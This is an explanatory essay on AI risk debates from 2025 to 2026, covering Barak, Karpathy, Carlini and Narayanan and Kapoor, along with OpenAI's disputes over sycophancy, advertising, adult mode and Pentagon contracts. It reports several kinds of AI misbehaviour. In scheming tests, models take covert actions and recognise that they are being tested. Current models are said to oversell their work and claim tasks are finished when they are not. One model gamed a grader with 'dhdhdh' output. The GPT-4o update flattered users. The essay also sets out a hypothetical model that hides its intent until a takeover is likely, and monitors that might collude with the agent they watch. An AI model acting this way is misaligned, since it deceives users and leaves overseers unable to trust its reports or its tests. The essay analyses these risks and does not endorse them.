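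Other readers described how that could happen. A model clever enough to cause moderate harm might realise that doing so would only get it shut down, and wait. If its chance of a successful takeover rose by one percentage point a day and it waited until that chance reached 23%, its developers would see nothing wrong for 22 days. Barak replied that several companies would be running many copies, and that some copies would give themselves away. This is a good answer if the copies make different mistakes, but a weaker one if they all reason alike.

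Barak wrote that humanity is "still perfectly capable of blowing all its shots", and he did not claim that people would learn from the failures they saw.

### Surface obedience

Soares accuses staff at AI companies of mistaking surface obedience for deep alignment. He and Yudkowsky argue that training rewards behaviour, so good behaviour shows a developer only how the system acts under present conditions. They say that how it would act with real power depends on its goals, which nobody can yet infer from its behaviour.

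Barak has evidence against the strongest version of this charge. He helped write a 2025 study in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety organisation, tested models for *scheming*, the covert pursuit of goals their users did not give them. Teaching OpenAI's o3 model rules against deception, and training it to reason about them, cut its rate of covert actions in tests from 13% to 0.4%. So OpenAI's researchers know that a model can appear obedient without being so, and they test for it. But models sometimes recognised the tests, which may explain part of the improvement. One of Barak's co-authors told him that, as models get better at recognising tests, observed misbehaviour will by default fall to zero and "it will seem like progress".

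Greenblatt thinks current AI systems don't behave well even on the surface. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs Seem Pretty Misaligned to Me*, he reports that they oversell their work, play down problems and say they have finished when they clearly haven't, mostly on large or difficult tasks. He says that many people, especially AI company employees, wrongly believe that current systems are genuinely trying to do what they should. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic considers most current models "pretty well aligned", but he titled his essay *Alignment Remains a Hard, Unsolved Problem*. So at least some company employees distinguish between good behaviour today and a solution for superintelligence.

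### The four fake graphs

In March 2026, Barak summarised where he thought AI safety stood in *The State of AI Safety in Four Fake Graphs*. He called the graphs fake because he had drawn them from intuition, so they are not evidence for his views.

*Capability is rising exponentially.* This graph has the best evidence. Barak cited revenue growth and METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete, judged by how long they take a person. He thought the curve might be starting to bend upwards as AI helped to develop AI. METR's later estimate that Anthropic's pace had doubled supports this view.

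*Alignment is improving, but not fast enough for the higher stakes.* Barak said that more capable models follow their specifications better, but they still cheat, say dishonest things and give way to inputs designed to mislead them. Suppose a model takes a million actions a day and makes one serious mistake in every 10,000, or 100 a day. If its successor is ten times as reliable but people let it take 100 million actions a day, it will make 1,000 serious mistakes a day. Some of these may do more damage because people trust the successor with more important work.

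*Models show little scheming or collusion.* Barak called this perhaps the most important good news so far, because humans can no longer reliably supervise AI and developers now use models to monitor other models. In a later comment, he said he would never let one twin supervise the other's exam, yet OpenAI regularly has one copy of a model monitor another. He argued that this works because each copy follows its own prompt. If models had lasting goals of their own, 100 monitors and the agent they were watching could all agree on what to report. He said evidence of such goals would change his mind. He also thought it would be a bad idea to replace many separate agents with one system that remembers everything and talks to everyone.

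The evidence for this graph is weaker than Barak's emphasis suggests. As readers pointed out, many theories of scheming predict that it will appear only once models are capable enough, so a low rate now is weak evidence of a low rate later. Monitoring may also fail without any collusion, because even an honest monitor has less evidence to use if a model's reasoning becomes hard to follow. *An Alien Mind* (Mowshowitz, September 2026) called the "lack of monitorability" of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra alarming.

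Barak considered it the worst news that society is not getting ready for AI. He listed biological and cyber threats, economic disruption, laws to protect democracy, and international cooperation, but did not measure any of them. Experts have since said similar things. *Is It Already Too Late to Reduce Catastrophic AI Risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026) reported on a "pre-mortem" from Harvard's Kennedy School, which warned in October that companies must act now. Barak thought the lack of preparation was perhaps the best argument for pausing AI development, but he opposed a pause because he considered it impractical and was not confident that governments would use the time wisely.

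### "You will be OK"

On 1 January 2026 Barak addressed young people frightened by AI in *You Will Be OK* (Barak, 2026). He declined to debate p(doom), the probability of doom. He advised them that if they can't influence that probability, they should concentrate on the chance that doom doesn't happen, as Americans and Russians did during the Cold War. He added that companies and governments should still prepare for the worst.

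Many readers objected that the title states a fact about the future, while most of the post is advice about how to live. Barak explained the same day that he was predicting AI would most likely improve life enormously for the vast majority of people, and recommending that readers live as though this were true. He conceded that a more accurate title would have included "most likely". One reader replied that people rightly plan for outcomes with much less than a 50% chance of happening, which is why they avoid smoking. Barak's post had already recommended sensible precautions, such as wearing seat belts, so the two disagreed less than it seemed.

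A better objection was that he had misunderstood what young people were afraid of. Several were worried about work and about planning their lives while experts contradict one another. One said it was easier to feel safe as a Harvard professor with a well-paid job at OpenAI, and compared him to someone on a hill reassuring a village on the beach as a tsunami approaches. Barak answered that nobody is on a hill if the danger is extinction. He largely conceded the point about jobs, admitting that he was more secure than they were and had addressed only part of what people fear. He hoped economic growth would pay for a stronger safety net, but said this would depend on politics.

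### Barak and OpenAI since the summer of 2026

In his review of the book, Barak had named the self-improvement loop that Chollet doubted as one way a sudden break with the past could happen. Each AI would have to train a better successor with less computing power than its own training had taken. In September 2025 he saw no sign that the field was heading that way, because faster progress would also need new chips and data centres.

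Some of the people who now help to run OpenAI are more worried. In *Personal Statement on Joining the OpenAI Board*, Christiano (2026) wrote in September that there was a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", driven by AI that automates AI research. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, expects AI to be improving itself within a few years and thinks nobody is prepared, according to Mowshowitz.

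Barak's autumn course at Harvard gave the subject two sessions, in September and November. The page for Harvard's *CS 2881 AI Safety* (2026) also lists a question-and-answer session with Altman. It refers prospective students to an essay that Barak published in July, *It's 2030 and We Fucked Up. How Did It Happen?*

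## Karpathy and Carlini: technical doubts revised in public

Barak expects fast progress, but Andrej Karpathy and Nicholas Carlini both doubted what language models could do. They later said publicly that the models had exceeded their expectations. Their changes of mind help test the claim that AI is overhyped, because each had been fairly specific about what models could not do. Both now work at Anthropic, so they have a financial interest in the models' success.

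### Karpathy's "decade of agents"

Karpathy was a founding member of OpenAI, led Tesla's work on self-driving cars from 2017 to 2022, and by October 2025 was running an education company, Eureka Labs. People in the AI industry were calling 2025 the year of agents. In an interview that month, published as *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that this would be the decade of agents. He used coding agents every day and found them impressive, but he thought it would take about ten years to make an agent that could do the work of an employee or an intern.

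Karpathy had just finished nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code that build a simple version of ChatGPT from start to finish, and AI agents had been little help. For example, he had written his own routine for coordinating eight processors, and the models kept suggesting the standard one, which is common in code on the internet. He concluded that models were poor at writing code unlike anything that already existed. AI research needs a lot of such code, so he also doubted that AI would soon speed up its own development.

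Another problem was that models couldn't learn on the job. A model starts each new session from the same point, whereas a person corrected on Monday usually remembers the correction on Tuesday. Karpathy suspected that sleep helps people turn the day's events into lasting knowledge.

Karpathy's most technical complaint was about reinforcement learning. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a maths problem and three of them reach the right answer. Training then makes every step in those three attempts more likely, including any wrong turns. Karpathy called this "sucking supervision through a straw", because a long piece of work produces only one small piece of feedback. Developers can use a second model to grade each step, but the first model then learns to produce outputs that the grader wrongly scores highly. In one case he described, a model's solutions trailed off into "dhdhdhdh" and the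 grader still gave them full marks, because its training data had contained nothing like them.

Karpathy's experience at Tesla also made him cautious. In about 2014 he had a perfect ride in one of Google's self-driving cars, yet a decade later such cars were still rare. He explained the delay as a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine of reliability, one that works 99% has two, and each further nine takes about as much work as the last. His team at Tesla got through two or three nines in about five years. At that pace, getting from 90% to 99.999% would take seven to ten years. This is close to his forecast for agents, though he said that came from intuition. Patel objected that carmakers had to teach their systems basic perception, whereas language models start with a broad understanding of the world. He added that copying software costs far less than building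 cars. Karpathy accepted the point about cost but doubted that models understood as much as Patel thought.

Karpathy expected even true AGI to leave economic growth at about 2% a year. He had looked for the effect of computers and the iPhone in GDP figures and could not find it, because new technologies spread slowly. Patel replied that AGI would supply labour itself, as if billions of extra workers had arrived, and that growth had sped up before, in the Industrial Revolution. Karpathy said he was willing to be convinced.

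Roytburg (2025) reported that the interview "sent shockwaves through the tech world". Many who welcomed it as an antidote to hype may have missed how uneasy Karpathy was about the long run, despite his scepticism about what AI would be able to do in the next few years. He thought people would most likely lose both control and understanding gradually, as they delegated more to autonomous systems that competed with one another. Achiam had similarly said that AI won't have to take the power people give it freely.

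### What changed in December

In November 2025 Karpathy still wrote about 80% of his code by hand. In December he left about 80% to agents (The Decoder, *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*, 2026). In February he said that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since" (quoted in Willison, 2026). In March he said that he had hardly typed a line of code since December (Ma, *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn’t written a line of code in months*, 2026).

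That month he also described setting an agent to work on nanochat, a program that agents had earlier been little help with. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found about 20 changes that together cut training time by 11%. This is evidence against his earlier doubt that AI would soon help with AI research, but not a full refutation, because improving an existing program against a measurable score is easier than inventing a new kind of program.

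The Decoder exaggerated when it described Karpathy as completely reversing course. In January he still complained that agents acted on wrong assumptions, failed to ask questions and wrote 1,000 lines where 100 would do. He had listed some of the same faults in October, but by January agents saved him time overall. Suppose a job takes an hour by hand, checking an agent's attempt takes ten minutes, and a failed attempt adds another 90 minutes. If the agent fails 60% of the time, using it takes 64 minutes on average, so doing the job by hand is faster. If it fails 40% of the time, using it takes 46 minutes. A moderate gain in reliability can therefore lead a sensible programmer to switch to agents almost overnight, even without a sudden jump in their ability.

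Karpathy now describes what models can do as "jagged". He discussed this at an event for founders in April and wrote it up as *Sequoia Ascent 2026* (2026). *Andrej Karpathy on Software 3.0, Jagged Intelligence*, a summary by Podcast Alpha (2026), includes one of his examples. A model that can reorganise a 100,000-line program may still advise someone to walk to a car wash 50 metres away, even though the car has to get there too. Karpathy attributes this to developers using reinforcement learning mostly where a computer can check the answer. The method he called terrible in October therefore explains both the models' strengths in programming and some of their gaps elsewhere.

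In May 2026 Karpathy joined the Anthropic team that runs the first and largest stage of training, according to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that his job is to build a group that uses Claude, Anthropic's model, to speed up research on that stage. The previous October he had called such self-improvement "business as usual", no different in kind from programmers using search engines. He does not appear to have withdrawn his forecast of 2% growth.

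Karpathy may still have been right to call the industry's claims about agents hype, since his own attempts to use agents had mostly failed as of October 2025. Those claims came true for programming about two months later.

### Carlini's wide error bars

Carlini is a security researcher known for finding ways to attack machine-learning systems. In 2019, when he worked at Google, OpenAI held a dinner to discuss the possible dangers of GPT-2, an early language model. He went to argue that the company's caution was unreasonable. GPT-2 did no damage, but Carlini later wrote that he had been right for the wrong reasons. He said the model was harmless only because it was incompetent, and that people were right to worry about its successors.

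Until about 2021, Carlini regarded language models as toys. He was fairly sure that a system trained to predict the next word could not stay coherent for more than a few paragraphs. In March 2025, shortly before moving from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, he posted *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, in which he wrote, "I was wrong. I have changed my mind."

Carlini remained uncertain after revising his doubts. He said he would not be surprised if models did most economically useful mental work better than human experts within three to five years, or if they only became cheaper and somewhat better. He expected something in between and advised everyone to keep wide error bars.

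Carlini's argument against a firm upper limit starts with an analogy, in which people try to reach the moon by building taller towers and then hot-air balloons. Physics explains why both must fail. Nobody has found a comparable law for language models. Instead, researchers have named a series of tasks that models could never do, and models later did them. Carlini listed some supposed limits, such as learning from a few examples or playing chess better than the players in the training data, and noted that models had already passed some of them. The last one he could think of was producing new knowledge. He advised sceptics to write down in advance which achievement would change their minds.

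Another argument for a plateau is that progress in AI could stall for lack of money, as human space exploration did. NASA's share of the US federal budget rose about fortyfold in its first seven years, and an observer in the 1960s could reasonably have expected bases on the moon and people on Mars. Then funding fell, and half a century later nobody had walked on the moon again. The cost of the largest language-model training runs had risen from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions in five years, so progress could stop if investors lost patience. Carlini feared that hype might cause this by making the public sick of AI before it delivered real benefits.

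### Machines of ruthless efficiency

A few days later, he explained his worries in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* (2025). Most of the harms he described can arise without superhuman intelligence, because models do tolerable work very cheaply, never tire and have no conscience.

Fraud is the simplest example. A convincing email that seems to come from someone's boss can take a criminal hours of research. To use invented figures, suppose this work costs $200 per target and one target in 100 sends $5,000. The criminal then loses $150 per target on average, and can profit only by choosing rich victims. If a model does the research for $1, the criminal makes $49 per target on average without choosing rich victims, even if the emails are no better than a person would write.

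Surveillance becomes cheaper in the same way. Governments and companies can already record where people go and what they write, but they need staff to analyze the records. Using a model removes most of the cost of that staff. It also removes a safeguard, because a human analyst may refuse to do the work or may tell the press. Governments could also enforce every minor law against everyone who broke it.

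Carlini also expected millions of small mistakes. Landlords and employers already use models to screen applicants, who often can't find out why they were turned down. A model given a task beyond its abilities may attempt it anyway, while an employee would usually speak up. He feared a billion dollars of harm spread over a few hundred million people more than he feared a single disaster. Each person would lose a few dollars, too little for most of them to go to court. Attackers could also cause mistakes on purpose, perhaps by adding a string of nonsense to a fraudulent loan application so that the bank's model approves it.

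Carlini mentioned addictive content and personalised propaganda only briefly, but returned to the subject in *Are large language models worth it?* (2025), based on a talk he gave to language-model researchers that October. Chollet had feared systems that choose what people read, and a language model can also write it. Carlini cited a lawsuit in which parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged their 16-year-old son to kill himself. He also cited Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, which for a time searched for Musk's opinion before answering questions about Israel and the Palestinians. Its developers said they had not intended this and had fixed it.

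Carlini gave at least a 10% chance that US unemployment would exceed 10% within five years if governments did nothing. He said many individuals displaced by machines in the past suffered badly, although the usual reply, that such workers have always found other work, is true of whole economies in the long run. He also expected money that now goes to drivers and call-centre staff to go to the owners of the machines.

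Carlini thought AI could concentrate power in a similar way, though he held this view tentatively because politics is outside his field. A dictator depends on many people to police the country and run its finances, and has to keep them reasonably content. If AI did their work, the dictator would have far fewer people to keep happy.

He thought AI doom was "strictly less likely" than these harms and would come after them. An AI able to kill everyone would also be able to do lesser damage, and people would see that damage first. The rules and institutions they created in response could then be extended to the larger danger. He hoped this would let people who worry about present harms and people who worry about extinction work together.

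If extinction can only happen after the lesser harms, it cannot be more likely than they are. But Carlini named two ways his plan could fail. Models might go from generally capable to superhuman within weeks, and extinction could then come before anyone had time to respond to smaller harms. Or the smaller harms might come first, as he expected, but governments might do too little about them because laws change more slowly than technology.

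In the October talk he said he mostly disagreed with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares. But he told his audience to find proper counterarguments instead of dismissing the book as science fiction, and said he now spent about half his time on risks he would once have dismissed the same way. He also rejected the complaint that existential risk distracts from present harms, because researchers' skills are not interchangeable. He wanted to recruit people who were making models more capable, not people already working on another kind of safety. By his count, about 80% of the conference's papers were about improving language models, and 10% to 20% had something to do with safety.

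One of Carlini's predictions soon came true. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, he had set aside the case of models that could find unknown flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers, because they could too obviously cause havoc. *Black-hat LLMs* (2026), a summary of a talk he gave about a year later, reports that he and his colleagues had used Claude, with little more than a single command, to find several such flaws that attackers could exploit remotely.

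### "AI as Normal Technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who recommended resilience as the main defence against catastrophe, have never been insiders at a leading laboratory. But their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute offers the most developed theory of why AI could be both important and manageable. They call AI a "normal" technology, meaning a tool that people can control and that will change society at the pace people and institutions adapt. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word doesn't imply that AI is minor. They consider superintelligence, as people usually describe it, an incoherent idea.

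Narayanan's slides based on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay divide the process into stages:

1. *Invention.* Researchers develop a method, such as the large language model.
2. *Innovation.* Companies turn it into a product, such as an AI code editor.
3. *Early adoption.* Individuals start to use the product, for example to make simple apps.
4. *Adaptation.* People and organisations change how they work to take advantage of it.

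The stages move at different speeds. A laboratory can double a model's score on a test in months, but a hospital that wants to use the model has to test it on patients' records, retrain staff and settle who is liable for mistakes. Factory owners gained little when they first replaced steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came decades later, after they had redesigned their factories around the motors.

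Test scores are also a poor guide to usefulness. A model may pass the bar exam, but a lawyer's daily work is different from answering exam questions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it in a hospital. They therefore expect the economic effects to take decades even if models improve quickly. Slow adoption would also give people time to find and correct failures.

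The blogger Scott Alexander disagreed in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). He argued, among other things, that people adopt AI without waiting for their institutions, since many doctors and other professionals were already using chatbots at work. In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with some of the researchers behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI kills nearly everyone by 2030. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until somebody built a very strong form of AGI, that such an AGI would not be normal if it came soon, and that alignment was unsolved. They therefore disagreed mainly about whether such a system was close. Kapoor has also softened his view of existential risk. He and Narayanan had written in a book that this risk should not "detract" from more immediate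 harms, but Carlini reports that Kapoor now publicly regrets the word.

People can also stretch the theory too far, by arguing that AI should go unregulated because it is normal. A favourable review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, points out that the argument does not apply to laws on harms that AI already causes or soon will, such as deepfakes and lost jobs.

Carlini's work suggests a more serious weakness. Hospitals adopt AI slowly because its mistakes can harm patients, but an attacker loses almost nothing when an attempt fails. In his October talk he described a test in which models look for known security flaws in about a thousand programs. The best model at first found about 13% of the flaws, but a newer one found 66% when it had 30 tries at each. No hospital would accept a tool that needed so many attempts, but it suits an attacker, who can easily tell which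 attempt worked. In Karpathy's terms, criminals need far fewer nines of reliability than businesses do, so harmful uses can spread while useful ones are still waiting for approval. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that defenders may use the same models to find the flaws first, but that helps only if defenders also fix them in time.

### Was AI's ability overhyped?

Most forecasters underestimated AI progress. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions about AI. The public and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) were furthest off. AI experts came closer but still underestimated progress, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Even Todd, who had expected faster progress than most, predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult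 mathematics problems, would be 32% by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September.

High scores can mislead, as Narayanan, Kapoor and Carlini all warn. Solving a famous open problem is better evidence, because there is no solution to copy. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the best answers to certain hard problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction. The next month Anthropic and OpenAI both released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. Aaronson described these in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026).

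These proofs meet the last threshold on Carlini's list. He had suspected that most new ideas come from applying old ones to different problems, but a completely new construction is hard to explain that way. The proofs also rule out, at least in mathematics, the plateau he thought possible in March 2025. They do not address LeCun's doubts about the physical world.

The claim that AI's abilities were overhyped has therefore proved badly wrong in mathematics and programming, even though some company leaders promised a little too much. Anyone who, like Person A in the worked example, was calm about AI only because they thought it would stay weak now needs another reason to be calm.

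### Was its economic effect overhyped?

AI models look much less impressive on everyday work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its staff on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of that standard and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's benchmark index. The models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. The results come from one organisation, but they fit Narayanan and Kapoor's warning that benchmarks are a poor guide to usefulness, and some of the faults resemble those Karpathy complained of in January.

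Software is the best place to look for a large economic effect from AI, because programmers adopted agents within months. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026).

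A simple calculation shows how so much extra code could produce so little extra software. Suppose coding takes 36% of the time needed for a release, and deciding what to build, reviewing and testing take the rest. If AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast (an increase of 180%), a team can release 30% more software in the same time. Even if coding took no time, the team could release only about 56% more. Nobody has shown that this is the actual cause, and some of the extra code may belong to projects that people never meant to release. But the calculation illustrates why Narayanan and Kapoor expect the slowest parts of a process to determine how quickly AI changes it.

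AI companies' sales have grown much faster than forecasters expected. Superforecasters predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would together reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. This shows that customers want AI and will pay for it, but not that they produce much more as a result, since a company may spend heavily on agents before working out how to use them well.

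So far, claims that AI would quickly transform the economy look like hype, but claims about demand for it do not. Narayanan and Kapoor's theory fits this evidence better than predictions of sudden transformation or the belief that AI is useless. But a theory that predicts decades of gradual change will look right in its first few years even if it is wrong. A better test will come as agents take over reviewing and testing as well as coding. If releases and downloads then rise as fast as coding activity has, AI will have proved able to do the slow stages too, as Patel expected.

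## Disputes over products and military use, 2025 to 2026

More than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* (October 2026), so a small change in how it behaves or earns money affects a large share of the world's population. Between April 2025 and March 2026, OpenAI staff and advisers objected to four company decisions: a release, a source of income, a planned feature and a military contract.

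None of these objections depended on AI causing extinction, so they don't show what most of the objectors think about that risk. Boaz Barak, who joined the argument over the military contract, doubts that AI will end in catastrophe, but someone who expects a catastrophe could have made the same complaints.

### The update that flattered people

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update over sycophancy, the researchers' word for a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that, besides flattering users, the model had fuelled their anger, confirmed their doubts and urged them to act on impulse.

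OpenAI trains its updates partly by reinforcement learning, scoring each answer with several weighted reward signals, such as whether it is correct, helpful and safe. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked useful alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

For example, suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the ratings make up 20% of the total score, the frank answer scores higher overall, 0.74 to 0.66. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68, so training can produce a flattering model even if nobody at the company wants one.

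Before the launch, the update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some of the expert testers who talk to each new model felt its behaviour was slightly off, but they worried mostly about its tone and did not explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, even though its staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The safety tests that could stop a launch mainly covered harm caused by malicious users, whereas the users in this case had done nothing wrong.

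The company chose to rely on the numbers over the testers' impressions, and it finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The user trial was weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it had just trained the model to earn a thumbs-up. So the trial partly measured whether the training had worked, and gave little evidence of whether the result was good for people. The testers' impressions were vague, but they did not depend on those ratings.

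OpenAI said the launch was "the wrong call". It promised to treat faults such as deception and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even when the measurements looked good and the only evidence was a tester's judgement. This is the company's own account, but its main point is believable because a company gains little by admitting that it overruled its testers.

OpenAI also admitted that people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice and that this had not been a primary focus of its safety work. That October, *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. The estimates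 show how many vulnerable people a flattering update can reach in one weekend. They don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, since people in trouble may turn to it for help.

### Advertising beside intimate conversations

Zoë Hitzig, an economist, spent two years at OpenAI working on how it built and priced its models and on its early safety policies. She resigned on 9 February 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026), in the week the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. She gave her reasons in a *New York Times* essay, which DT Next reprinted.

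Hitzig did not think advertising was wrong. AI is expensive to run, and advertising can keep a good model available to people who could never pay $200 or more a month for the best subscriptions. But she feared that advertising based on what people had told ChatGPT could manipulate them in ways nobody yet knows how to detect, let alone prevent. Users had confided their medical fears, troubles in love and beliefs about God, partly because they thought the chatbot had nothing to sell them.

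OpenAI had promised to label the advertisements clearly, put them below the answers and keep them from influencing what ChatGPT says. Hitzig expected the first version to keep these promises but doubted that later versions would, because a company that comes to depend on advertising has a strong reason to loosen its own rules. She cited Facebook, which once promised users control over their data and a vote on policy changes. It later abolished the votes, and the Federal Trade Commission found that privacy changes advertised as giving people more control had made private information public.

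The GPT-4o episode gives her argument some support. OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, but a signal that rewarded pleasing people made the model sycophantic anyway, before the company had sold any advertising. OpenAI noticed within days because the flattery was obvious, but advertising might change a product over years, in steps too small for anyone to object to.

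She proposed three alternatives:

- *Cross-subsidy.* Businesses that use AI to do work they once paid employees for would pay a surcharge, and the money would fund free or cheap access for everyone else. American telephone companies already pay into a fund that keeps service affordable in rural areas.
- *Binding oversight.* A board of independent experts and users' representatives would decide which conversations advertisers can benefit from, and the company would have to obey.
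- *Independent control of data.* A trust or cooperative with a legal duty to users would hold their data. Members of MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative, decide case by case whether researchers may see their health records.

A company could adopt the second or third by itself. The surcharge would probably need a law, as the telephone fund did, because a business could otherwise switch to a competitor that didn't charge it.

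OpenAI responds that advertising pays for wider access. People who dislike the advertisements can pay for a subscription or accept fewer free messages a day. In March OpenAI reported that the test had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed the advertisements. It also announced trials in Canada, Australia and New Zealand. By 31 August advertising revenue had reached an annual rate of $1 billion, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By October the advertisements had reached 89 countries.

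The March results don't refute Hitzig's warning, because she had predicted that the first version would behave well. She hasn't been proved right either, since the company still says it follows the same principles. A billion dollars a year is only about a dollar for each weekly ChatGPT user, so managers who want more revenue have plenty of room to press for more advertisements, or for ones that make better use of what people have confided.

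### The adult mode

On 14 October 2025 OpenAI introduced a council of outside experts on mental health, child development and technology. The company wrote in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) that the council would advise and ask questions, but that "we remain responsible for the decisions we make". Hours later Altman wrote on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. He had not warned his staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*.

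Altman argued that OpenAI should "treat adult users like adults" and was not the world's moral police. The argument has some force, since adults can legally buy erotic fiction in a bookshop. Critics mostly objected to what a chatbot adds to such fiction and to the risk that minors would gain access.

When OpenAI briefed the council on its plan for an erotic chatbot in January 2026, the members unanimously opposed it, though the company had already told them that it meant to go ahead. They thought that people could become unhealthily dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find a way to use it. One member, thinking of users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, warned of a "sexy suicide coach". Employees feared compulsive use, a drift towards more extreme material, and people giving up real relationships.

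OpenAI planned to keep children out of adult mode with software that estimates a user's age. The *Journal* found that the software at one point mistook about 12% of minors for adults. OpenAI had around 100 million under-age users a week, so that error rate would have given as many as 12 million of them access. OpenAI replied that its system met industry standards and that no such system is foolproof, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. A developer can let fewer children through by treating every doubtful case as a child, but this also shuts out more adults, the feature's intended customers.

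Ryan Beiermeister, who led product policy at OpenAI, had opposed ChatGPT's adult mode. The company dismissed her in early January after a leave of absence and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague, as Landymore reported in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”*. According to TechRadar, she called the allegation "absolutely false", and OpenAI maintains that her departure had nothing to do with her objections. The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. Whatever the reason for the dismissal, it may have made colleagues more careful about objecting, because they knew it had followed her objections but couldn't see her personnel file.

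OpenAI postponed its erotic version of ChatGPT from December to the first quarter of 2026. In early March it delayed the launch again, saying it had more important products to finish, and later that month it shelved the plan indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which draws on the *Financial Times*, reports that models trained on sexual material also produced illegal scenarios, which were hard to filter out. It also reports that some investors asked why the company would risk its reputation for a "relatively small upside" while it faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths.

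OpenAI said it would first study the long-term effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment, which is close to what its advisers had wanted. The advisers had unanimously opposed the project in January, but OpenAI shelved it only after engineering problems and complaints from investors. The feature still had no launch date in September, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

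### The Pentagon contracts

Anthropic's Claude was the first AI model in the American military's most sensitive systems. In February 2026 Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on the right to use the model for all lawful purposes. Defence officials said that they did not intend to conduct mass surveillance, and that they mainly objected to a private company dictating how the government could use AI for national security.

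Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) reported that Altman told staff in a memo on Thursday 26 February that OpenAI had the same red lines as Anthropic. He still wanted a Pentagon contract, and wrote that he would meet the company's safety teams the next day before deciding and hold an all-staff meeting as soon as he could. On 27 February the government moved to blacklist Anthropic as a "supply-chain risk", and within hours Altman announced OpenAI's own agreement.

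Nearly 50 people at OpenAI and 175 at Google had already signed an open letter, "We will not be divided", The Decoder reported. It asked their leaders to refuse the two uses that Anthropic had refused. By 10 March it had nearly 900 signatures, according to *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026). More than 30 employees of the two companies also filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. They included Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had defended the company's treatment of Timnit Gebru in 2020. In the brief, they argued that punishing a leading American company would damage the country's competitiveness, an argument that people with very different opinions of military AI could accept.

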